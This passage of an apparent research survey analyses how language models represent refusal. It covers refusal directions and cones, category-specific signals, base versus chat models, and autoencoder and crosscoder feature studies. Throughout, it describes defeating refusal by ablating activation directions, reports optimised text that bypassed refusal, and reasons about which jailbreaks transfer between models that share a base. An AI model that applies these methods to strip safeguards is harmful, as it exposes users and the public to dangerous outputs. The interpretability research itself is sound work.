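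Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard. Each further direction was less effective on its own, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four independent directions together defeated refusal more often than ablating the difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement, so removing more directions is not enough alone. The independent directions appear to affect different parts of the refusal process.

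Intervening on a direction can disable refusal even if that direction plays no part in normal refusals. To test whether prompts can affect the independent directions, the researchers optimised text to weaken one of them when added to a harmful request. The text did weaken it, and bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. But the researchers had also optimised the text to make the model comply, so weakening the direction may not have caused the success.

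They also acknowledge that every search aimed at the same target answers, which came from models whose difference of means they had ablated or increased. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. The experiments make it unlikely that only one direction can control refusal, but they do not establish how many directions a model normally uses.

### Different reasons for refusing

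Models decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks for something nobody can know, or requires an ability the model lacks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated a separate direction for each of its 11 categories, which include these cases as well as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' refusal directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Hate speech and help with crimes were the closest pair, while help with crimes and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.40. Recalculating the same category's direction with other prompts from the same source gave similarities of about 0.96 or higher, so noise from small samples alone does not explain these differences. The categories formed two broad groups, one for safety and policy and another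 for requests that were impossible or unclear.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised Gemma's refusal rate above 90% for harmful and harmless requests alike. The reason it gave depended on the direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it described the request as unclear in 76% of refusals. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama 3 8B, which most often gave safety reasons even with the direction for requests that treat it as a person.

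The researchers looked for a common basis with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that most often activated more strongly on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. This is the main evidence for a shared core of refusal features. But 1,000 features is a long list when ten were enough to steer refusal. The researchers also compared most categories against the same harmless requests, which may have increased the overlap.

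The ablation results support the shared core less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that a direction mixed evenly from all categories reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, but in the detailed results those figures come from directions built in other ways. The even mixes reversed 27% to 46% on average, while a direction from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, reversed 60.5% to 87.1%, depending on the model.

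The individual category directions did worst in Gemma, where none reversed more than about 14% of refusals. One of these weak directions came from WildGuardMix and reversed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while the other direction from that dataset reversed 75.8%. The choice of prompts evidently has a large effect, so a direction may fail only because it was poorly estimated, and the weak results don't show that each category has its own mechanism.

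Even an effective direction can work poorly on some kinds of refusal. In Gemma, the better WildGuardMix direction reversed 96% of safety and policy refusals but only 25% of refusals of impossible or unclear requests. The gap was much smaller in Llama 3 8B, where the rates were 64.5% and 53.3%.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Requests in different categories usually differ in topic and wording, so their directions could differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. To avoid this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set included an unanswerable request, such as one about something that does not exist, and an unsafe request, such as one seeking private information. The other two prompts were versions of these requests, changed just enough that the model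 could properly answer them.

The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they averaged the difference in the model's activations between refused requests and their answerable versions. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. They were also similar in two newer models and with a second set of prompts.

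Son and colleagues then measured how far each direction extends along the line midway between them. For directions of length one with cosine similarity *c*, this is

projection on the midway direction = √((1 + *c*)/2).

A similarity of 0.70 gives 0.92, and 0.79 gives 0.95, exactly the range they report. The large common component therefore follows from the similarity, so it is not further evidence for it. The directions might also be similar partly because the researchers used similar edits to make both kinds of request answerable, such as replacing a problematic person or document with an ordinary one.

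The overlap was asymmetric. When Son and colleagues trained a classifier to tell unsafe requests from their answerable versions, it was 80% to 86% accurate on the unanswerable requests. A classifier trained on the unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The signal for safety refusals seems to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal share, while the signal for unanswerable requests seems to contain more that is specific to them.

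The type-specific parts became prominent mainly in the last layers. To interpret each direction, the researchers looked at which words would become more likely if the model produced its output from that direction alone. The common direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two kinds raised the likelihood of words about law and privacy on the safety side, and of words such as "presently" on the knowledge side. Adding a type-specific direction also changed the reason given in example refusals.

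Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Their evidence that refusal has shared and specific parts is stronger than their evidence for that order. Most of it consists of patterns in activations. When they added the directions to test their effects, refusals rose sharply in Llama but much less in Gemma. They also kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out ambiguous cases where a model might reach a refusal differently.

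*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gives causal evidence that refusals depend on features specific to the kind of refusal. It compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to answer questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Ablating the features most aligned with the direction for one kind of refusal mainly reduced refusals of that kind, and the two kinds depended on features in different layers.

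### How one ablation can stop a process with many parts

These findings are compatible, because ablating a single direction can stop a model from refusing even if refusal is not one-dimensional. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal reaches 5 units. A harmful request produces 6 units along a direction common to all refusals and 3 along a direction specific to safety. The total is 9, so the model refuses. Ablating the common direction leaves 3 units, so the model complies. Ablating only the safety-specific direction leaves 6, so the model still refuses, though perhaps with a different explanation.

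The cones have a similar explanation. If a model refuses only when contributions from several directions total at least 10, and three directions contribute 4 each, ablating any one of them lowers the total from 12 to 8 and stops the refusal. A researcher who ablated any one of the three could conclude that it was the single refusal direction. Real networks are more complicated than a sum with a threshold, but any process that needs several contributions at once can behave this way.

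Geometry may also explain why adding a category's direction can cause refusals of every kind while ablating it stops few. Let *u* be the category direction and θ the angle between *u* and the shared direction, both of length one. If an activation extends *m* units along the shared direction, ablating *u* leaves

*m*(1 − cos²θ)

of that shared part. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablation removes only a quarter of it, and with 0.9 it removes 81%. Addition has no such limit. Adding *k* units of *u* adds *k* cos θ units along the shared direction, so a large enough *k* will trigger refusal even if the similarity is low.

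This cannot explain all the results. In Gemma, the hate speech direction was very close to the one for help with crimes, yet ablating it reversed fewer than 1% of refusals in the safety and policy group. Either what these two directions have in common is not the shared direction that matters, or effects between layers, which the formula ignores, are important.

### What descendants might share

If refusal depended on just one direction in each model, researchers could compare descendants simply by measuring the angle between their directions. A jailbreak that works by lowering the activations' projection onto that direction in one descendant should tend to work on another with the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the two should have no more of these jailbreaks in common than models from different bases do.

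If refusal is represented by a cone, the angle between two siblings' difference-in-means directions can make the siblings look less alike than they are. They might inherit the same cone, but differences in their safety data could make these directions point to different parts of it. Ablating one sibling's direction in the other is a better test. If refusal has several independent directions, siblings can also inherit only some of them. For example, if they share three out of five, a jailbreak that weakens a shared direction could defeat both siblings, while a jailbreak that weakens any other direction would defeat only one.

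Because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, siblings could also inherit only a representation of harm from their base and each learn to connect it to refusal. Jailbreaks that hide the harm in a request should then transfer well between siblings, even when the models' developers used different safety data. The success of jailbreaks that leave the harm recognisable but prevent refusal should depend more on each model's post-training. A model fine-tuned from a released chat model also inherits the connection between harm and refusal, so both kinds of jailbreak should transfer unless the fine-tuning disrupts that connection.

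If refusal has a shared core and specific parts, models built on the same base should agree most on jailbreaks that weaken the core. New safety data or task fine-tuning could change the specific parts, and so change how a model explains its refusals or handles a particular kind of request, while leaving the core intact. Agreement between models with the same base should then fall when their safety data differ, but remain higher than agreement between models with different bases. Chang and colleagues observed this pattern when they replaced the safety data, but it would also appear if models with the same base shared only their general understanding of text.

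## What base models contain before safety training

When two companies separately train the same base model to refuse, their models can inherit only what the base already contains. Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training, and in at least two of them the chat version's refusal direction already controls those refusals. In other base models, researchers have found little or no trace of that direction. Models that share a base probably inherit the parts that post-training uses to build refusal more often than they inherit a complete refusal mechanism.

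### Refusals from base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests before any safety training. Many researchers had assumed that refusal came entirely from post-training, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict text. In 2024, researchers tested this assumption on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each base model and its chat version 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted the replies that began with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%.

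The researchers then calculated one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, and tested both in the base model. Adding a direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, but could also make the base models refuse harmless ones. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, ablating a direction stopped nearly all refusals. These two models seem to have had a working refusal mechanism that post-training only strengthened.

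LLaMA 1 was the exception. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and ablation did not stop the refusals. The chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations when it refused, while the base model was blunt or claimed that it did not understand the request or could not do the task. Models represent refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety partly along different directions, so a direction calculated from harmful requests may not have captured LLaMA 1's refusals.

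A base model can refuse without aiming to prevent harm. People often write that they cannot help or do not know how, so a base model that continues a conversation with an "assistant" may predict such a reply. Counting refusal phrases cannot distinguish such replies from refusals made in response to danger.

### The objection about training data

The Qwen and Gemma base models may have learned to refuse by imitating finished chatbots. Alibaba has disclosed that Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also contain its conversations, including its refusals. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would leave fewer examples of people answering harmful requests.

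Developers can also put refusals into pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web texts that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a related method, which adds regular reflections on safety to pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, but only 2.92% and 1.01% of the time on two trained with such reflections. Pretraining data alone can thus change how a base model responds to harmful prompts, although an attack can fail without the model explicitly refusing.

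The 2024 experiments included LLaMA 1 because its web data predate ChatGPT. A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public text collection, and it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. A model that declines everything would also score 100%, so this figure does not show that Pythia recognised harm.

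The results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia answer only part of the objection, because they show that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts, but not that ordinary text produces the mechanism found in the Qwen and Gemma bases. Of the two models, the researchers tested directions only in LLaMA 1, where ablation failed. LLaMA 1 is also an older and less capable model, so the absence of chatbot text may not be the reason ablation failed.

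If a base model learned to refuse from ChatGPT's conversations, every model built on it still inherits the refusal mechanism. The mechanism's origin matters more for predicting which other base models will have one.

### Directions before and after post-training

If post-training strengthens a direction that the base already uses, the base's direction should also work in the chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three chat models and on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after ablation of the base's direction, and the percentage of harmless requests it refused before and after addition of that direction.

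| Model | Harmful, unchanged | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The base model's refusal direction had very little effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma. In Llama, it also had a very low cosine similarity to the refusal directions of both post-trained versions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They found, however, that a direction separating true from false statements in a base model worked about as well in its chat version, so directions can survive post-training and researchers can detect when they do.

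Two Qwen results in the table weaken the general conclusion. Ablating the base direction in Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as ablating Qwen's own direction did, yet Du and colleagues count Qwen among the failures. The chat direction also controls refusal in the Qwen base model, so Qwen is the best example of a refusal mechanism that existed before post-training and persisted through it.

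The other is the 85% in the second row. There, the base direction made a model refuse harmless requests, but ablating it had no effect. This can happen with weakly related directions.

Ablating the Llama base direction in the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, though adding it made the model refuse 59% of harmless requests. The direction's failure in the chat model is therefore weak evidence that post-training replaced a working mechanism. The base model may not have had one, or the estimated direction may have missed it.

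Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied five released versions of OLMo 2 1B, namely the base, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and three later versions. Labunets calculated a refusal direction in each from 60 harmful requests and a harmless comparison set, then measured how much ablating it reduced refusals. Ablation had almost no effect in the base. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly everything and ablation reduced refusals, though it reduced them much more after preference training. The directions from all four post-trained versions were closely aligned.

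This direction seems to first appear during supervised fine-tuning, which fits Labunets' view that refusal training creates it. But the OLMo 2 base rarely refused, so ablation had almost nothing to reduce. Adding the final direction to the base would be more informative because it would show whether the base could already turn that signal into a refusal. Labunets acknowledges that the base may have other refusal mechanisms that this method does not find. The stages also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot show what caused each change.

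A larger base model contains a weak but measurable trace of its chat version's refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and chat versions of OLMo 3 7B. The similarity was below 0.070 for 95% of random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations, so the trace is unlikely to be due to chance. Noisy estimates don't explain the low similarity, because directions calculated from different halves of the prompts were almost identical within each model.

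A similarity of 0.155 is too low for the base direction to be much use in the chat model, because ablating it would remove only about 2.4% (0.155²) of an activation's component along the chat direction. If Llama and Gemma resemble OLMo 3, this would explain why ablating the base direction left most of their refusals intact.

Reblitz-Richardson also examined 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during base training. The base direction became more stable from one checkpoint to the next, but its similarity to the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. However, all 13 came from the last stage of base training, after the developers had added instructions and worked reasoning to the training data. The flat trend therefore cannot show whether the trace came from ordinary text or from that added data.

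For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tracked directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. The paper contrasts the refusal figure of 0.155 with 0.999 for these moral directions, but this exaggerates the difference because 0.999 is the similarity between stages of base training. Between the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, the moral directions had a similarity of 0.757, so they rotated by about 41 degrees, compared with about 81 degrees for refusal.

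### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from testing transfer in opposite ways. Gemma 2 9B appears in both sets of experiments. The refusal direction from its chat model controls refusal in the base model, but the one from the base model hardly affects the chat model. Differences in training data or size can't explain this, because both sets of experiments use the same models.

The way researchers estimate the refusal direction can produce different results for a base model and its chat version, even if the same direction triggers refusal in both. Suppose both versions refuse when an activation extends far enough along the horizontal axis. In the chat model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones mainly along that axis, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The base model refuses less often, so harmful and harmless requests differ mostly in subject matter, and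 the difference of means points along (0.15, 0.99).

The base and chat models refuse along the same axis by construction, but the cosine similarity between the base direction and the chat direction is 0.15. Adding one unit of the chat direction to the base model's activations moves them a full unit towards refusal. Ablating the base direction in the chat model removes only 0.15², or about 2%, of the refusal signal.

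A low similarity therefore does not rule out an inherited mechanism, especially when the base seldom refuses. Comparing harmful requests that a base refused with those it answered would remove some of the difference in subject matter. Another way to address the problem would be to search for a direction by its effect on the base's behaviour, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for chat models.

Prompt format also matters. A short description of the assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, and the Gemma base mostly repeated requests or produced nonsense until researchers adapted the chat format for it. Du and colleagues used each chat model's official format but wrote simpler ones for some bases. For Llama, they took the base and chat refusal directions from different token positions. Their truthfulness tests, however, used the same text for every version of a model.

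Reblitz-Richardson took the refusal directions from a formatting token just before the reply. Post-training teaches a chat model to determine at that token whether to refuse, while pretraining does much less to make a base model store information about refusal there. The moral directions came from the words of the texts, which both models can process. This difference may account for part of the gap between 0.155 and 0.757.

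Training data probably explains why refusals from the Qwen and Gemma bases resemble a chatbot's and LLaMA 1's do not. It explains OLMo 3 less well, because that model had instruction data in its base training and still showed only a weak trace, though the data may have contained few refusals. Model size does not fit the pattern, since the model with the clearest continuity, Qwen 1.5, is the smallest, at half a billion parameters.

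The estimator and the prompt format are therefore the most likely reasons for the conflicting findings on directions. These results aren't enough to separate the two fully, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. A decisive test would give both versions of one model the same text and transfer directions each way between them.

### A working mechanism or the parts for one

A base model has a working refusal mechanism if it already refuses harmful requests. If it can represent harm and produce refusals but does not reliably connect the two, it has only the parts of that mechanism, and each developer's post-training must connect them.

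Many base models seem to contain the parts of a refusal mechanism before safety training. Lee and colleagues found that simple classifiers could separate harmful from harmless requests in base models, although vocabulary alone explained much of their success. Adding a direction to the activations of the LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1 base models made them refuse far more often. These models could already turn a suitable signal into a refusal, even though harmful requests did not reliably produce that signal.

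Du and colleagues also compared two models trained separately from the Llama 3.1 8B base, a supervised version from the Allen Institute for AI and Meta's Instruct model. The comparison was perhaps unintentional, because they treat the supervised version as an intermediate stage and suggest that later preference training made the Instruct model less prone to refuse. Ablating the supervised version's refusal direction in the Instruct model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, while ablating the base model's direction left them at 95%.

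The siblings therefore resembled each other more than the estimated base direction could explain. One would expect this if both rounds of training had connected the same inherited parts. Similar safety data could also have produced the resemblance, and without models from a second pretraining run there is no way to tell how much the shared base contributed.

Two models with similar representations may use them differently. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests in OLMo 3. Copying only the part within a broad set of moral directions reproduced 24% of the full effect on the model's refusal signal and 66% of the full effect on its moral judgements. Refusal seemed to depend mainly on a narrower signal for harm. With so few pairs, the difference between refusal and judgement is uncertain.

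In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar test reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Refusal in Llama apparently draws on moral information much more broadly. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this contrast does not show whether pretraining or post-training determines what information refusal uses.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three post-training methods to each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning about safety, and preference training. Training with reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal refusal process in all three models, and model architecture also had an influence. Models built on the same base can therefore differ in how they refuse because their developers chose different post-training methods.

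### Differences that appear only in later training

A base model's training can also affect refusal in ways that are invisible after supervised fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining one partly trained OLMo 2 1B base in six separate branches. Each branch received 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, differently filtered web pages, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers.

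All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, followed by the same preference training for helpfulness. Lu and colleagues repeated these stages three times. After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. No other branch differed significantly from the safety branch.

Preference training then reduced refusal in both branches. On test prompts that did not overlap with the safety text, the web branch lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch 24.0. The safety branch also lost less refusal when Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach both branches an arithmetic task. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

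Exposure to refusal phrases does not explain the protection, because the writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit. The synthetic educational text helped on some tests, for reasons that are unclear. Models that saw both safety text and filtered web pages lost an average of about 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 if it came first.

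The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were, so the safety branch had not simply become better at recognising danger. Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the refusal direction, but projections onto it did not clearly separate the branches, so this measurement did not capture what the last pretraining data had changed.

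Models built on the same base share its final pretraining data, so they may lose refusal at similar rates when their developers train them further. They would then fail about equally often, but not necessarily on the same prompts.

The effect may be small in released models. It shrank from 9.1 points when the added text was about 1% of earlier training to about 0.5 points when it was about 0.01%. In a second model family, Pythia, 500 million tokens of safety text again reduced the loss of refusal, from 25.3 to 10.5 points, but that base was also early in training. The middle stage of Olmo 3's base training was about 1.7% as large as the stage before it, so developers do use enough late data for such an effect to be possible. But developers mix many kinds of text in that stage, whereas Lu and colleagues gave each branch only one.

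## What fine-tuning changes in a model's features

Researchers have broken activations down into features to study what post-training does with the parts of a refusal mechanism that base models already contain. Their results suggest that chat models keep most of the base model's features but activate them in different situations. If so, models built on the same base would inherit many of the same features, and each developer's training would determine which ones lead to refusal. However, the most direct evidence about refusal comes from one small model, and methods designed to find new features have found some.

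### Testing a chat model with its base model's features

To rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, the first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, gives every feature a score. In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps only the highest scores, perhaps 100 out of tens of thousands, and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, stores a direction *d* for each feature and rebuilds the activation from the scores *z* that remain:

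rebuilt activation = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these parts to bring the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as Python code.

To test whether a chat model still uses its base model's features, researchers train an autoencoder on the base model's activations, then apply it unchanged to the chat model's. The autoencoder can only combine directions it learned from the base model, so it would reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly if the chat model relied heavily on other directions.

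In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features at each of three depths in each base model, on 2 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They then measured how much of the variation in activations each autoencoder failed to reproduce.

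Switching from pretraining text to chatbot conversations on the base model raised the unexplained share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text rather than fine-tuning. For the Qwen autoencoders, the unexplained share rose very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

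Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models. The chat-model autoencoders were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap may be larger with equal training.

The deepest layers in this test were about three-quarters of the way through each network, and transfer may fail beyond that point. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in gaps. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested. The last layers matter for refusal, since Lee and colleagues eliminated refusal by ablating a direction in the final layer alone.

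An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well without finding the model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK, the type used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43% and mostly missed the rare ones.

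On real activations, autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability. Successful transfer of an autoencoder between base and chat models is therefore good evidence that their activations have a similar overall structure, but weaker evidence that the two models use the same concepts.

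### Old features in new situations

Autoencoders trained on a base model might transfer to its chat version simply because fine-tuning barely changes most activations. To examine this, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across models was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers.

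For these tokens, the researchers asked whether the autoencoder came closer to the chat activation than the base activation did:

explained ratio = autoencoder's squared error on the chat activation / squared distance between the chat and base activations.

A ratio below 1 means the base model's features capture something about the chat activation that the base activation lacks. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

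The researchers also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, which gave overlaps of 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, they share about 18 at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at an overlap of 0.5. The researchers call this change feature drift. They think fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, rather than creating new ones.

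The measurements are also consistent with new features. With an explained ratio of 0.7, the autoencoder's error is 70% as large as the difference between the models. The autoencoder would make some of this error on any activation, but the rest could come from directions the base model lacked. The low overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a tiny change in an activation can swap the features ranked 100th and 101st.

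Features can change considerably even when activations change little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) further trained Gemma 3 1B, a released chat model, on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In a late layer, activations before and after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, while the feature scores had a similarity of only 0.71. Training on school mathematics instead also gave a feature similarity of 0.71, so safety training did not change the features more than mathematics training did.

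Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of a model's representations and disturbs some unrelated features, though the autoencoder's cut-offs may have magnified small shifts. Either way, similar activations do not guarantee that a fine-tuned version of a chat model has kept the original's refusal mechanism. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that task fine-tuning weakens refusal by shifting and distorting the representations that refusal depends on.

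### Rebuilding the refusal direction

To test whether refusal depends on features that have drifted, Galichin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B in four steps:

1. They gave the chat model harmful and harmless requests and applied the base-trained autoencoder to its activations just before the reply.
2. For each feature, they subtracted the average score on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then selected the 64 features with the largest differences.
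3. They combined the directions of these features, using no negative weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.
4. They ablated the combined direction in the chat model on 100 harmful requests, and added it on 100 harmless ones.

They then repeated the procedure with 64 features selected from the base model's activations. Only five features appeared in both sets. The safety score in the table is the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. It was 1.0 before ablation.

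| Result in the chat model | 64 features selected from the chat model | 64 features selected from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safety score after ablation | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Ablating the direction built from the chat selection worked as well as ablating the refusal direction itself. Both sets of features came from the same autoencoder, trained on the base model, and the researchers tested both in the same chat model. The features that controlled refusal best therefore had counterparts in the base model, but most of them were not the ones that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base model.

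This supports the idea that the chat model keeps the base model's features but uses them differently. It does not show that post-training leaves representations intact, since 59 of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests differed between the two models. Such a change could also help explain why Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of the Llama and Gemma base models had little effect in their chat versions.

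To test whether two models fine-tuned from the same base use the same features to refuse, researchers could apply an autoencoder trained on the base model to both and compare which features activate on harmful requests.

The experiment's main weakness is that the rebuilt direction only moderately resembles the real one. Their cosine similarity is 0.51, so even with the best scaling, the rebuilt direction leaves about three-quarters of the real refusal direction's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74).

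Some of the missing part may not matter, because a difference of means also captures differences in topic and writing style. Some of it could be new features. The strong ablation result does not settle the question, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that several different directions can disable refusal.

The base selection may also have done worse than the chat selection partly because its direction matched the target less closely. Its similarity to the target was only 0.34. The best 16 features from the chat model reached 0.37, and the researchers report successful control of refusal only with 32 or more features.

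Some of the 59 differences may come from prompt format rather than training, because the researchers used the official chat format for the chat model and a plain one for the base model.

A different kind of refusal provides further evidence that models reuse features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how the chat model Qwen3 1.7B declines questions it cannot answer. An autoencoder trained on the base model broke the refusal direction down into features for refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging, all of which also occur in ordinary writing.

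Pushing activations along this direction usually made the model begin with a refusal phrase, but only about a third of the replies were real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced real refusals at the same rate. Galichin and colleagues counted refusal phrases when they added directions, so their figure of 50% may overstate how often the model really refused. Their ablation test is more reliable because it measured whether the replies were harmful.

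### Methods that look for new features

An autoencoder trained only on the base model cannot find features that are new in the chat model. Researchers can look for these with a crosscoder, which is an autoencoder trained on both models together. For each token, a crosscoder produces one list of feature scores, but it stores two directions for every feature, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for rebuilding the chat model's. If a feature's base direction shrinks to nearly zero length while its chat direction does not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

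Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder method greatly overcounts features that are new in the fine-tuned model. The method penalised long directions during training, which could shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even if the feature was weakly present there. It could also label a feature as new when other features already represented the same concept in the base model.

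To detect these errors, the researchers took each supposedly new feature and calculated how strongly its chat direction should be scaled to best match the base model's activations (β_base) and the chat model's (β_chat). The ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. They applied this check separately to the part of each activation that the crosscoder reproduced and the part it missed. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that had seemed exclusive to the chat model failed. A crosscoder trained without the penalty on length made far fewer of these errors.

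Several of the features that passed relate to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes but not to a question about making a weapon. The chat-specific features also affect behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 features that the improved crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few tokens of a reply, adding the more specific half reduced the difference from the chat model's own predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

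Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, so this seems to contradict feature drift, but a crosscoder can make drift look like a new feature. Suppose both models represent apology with the same direction, which is active only on apologies in the base model but also on harmful requests in the chat model. The crosscoder gives each feature a single score that applies to both models, so it cannot turn the apology feature on for the chat model alone. It needs a second feature with a chat direction and no base direction. That feature will look new, even though its direction is the one both models already use for apology.

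Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones that activate differently. They also found that 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the formatting tokens that separate a conversation's turns. These tokens rarely appear in base models' training data, which is another reason old features might activate in new places.

Later crosscoders put more emphasis on finding differences between models. The version in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves a set of features for each model. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues reserved 80% of their features for differences and applied the method to ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones trained to give bad medical advice or treat false claims as true. As a check, they compared two identical copies of a model, and the method found no features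 exclusive to either.

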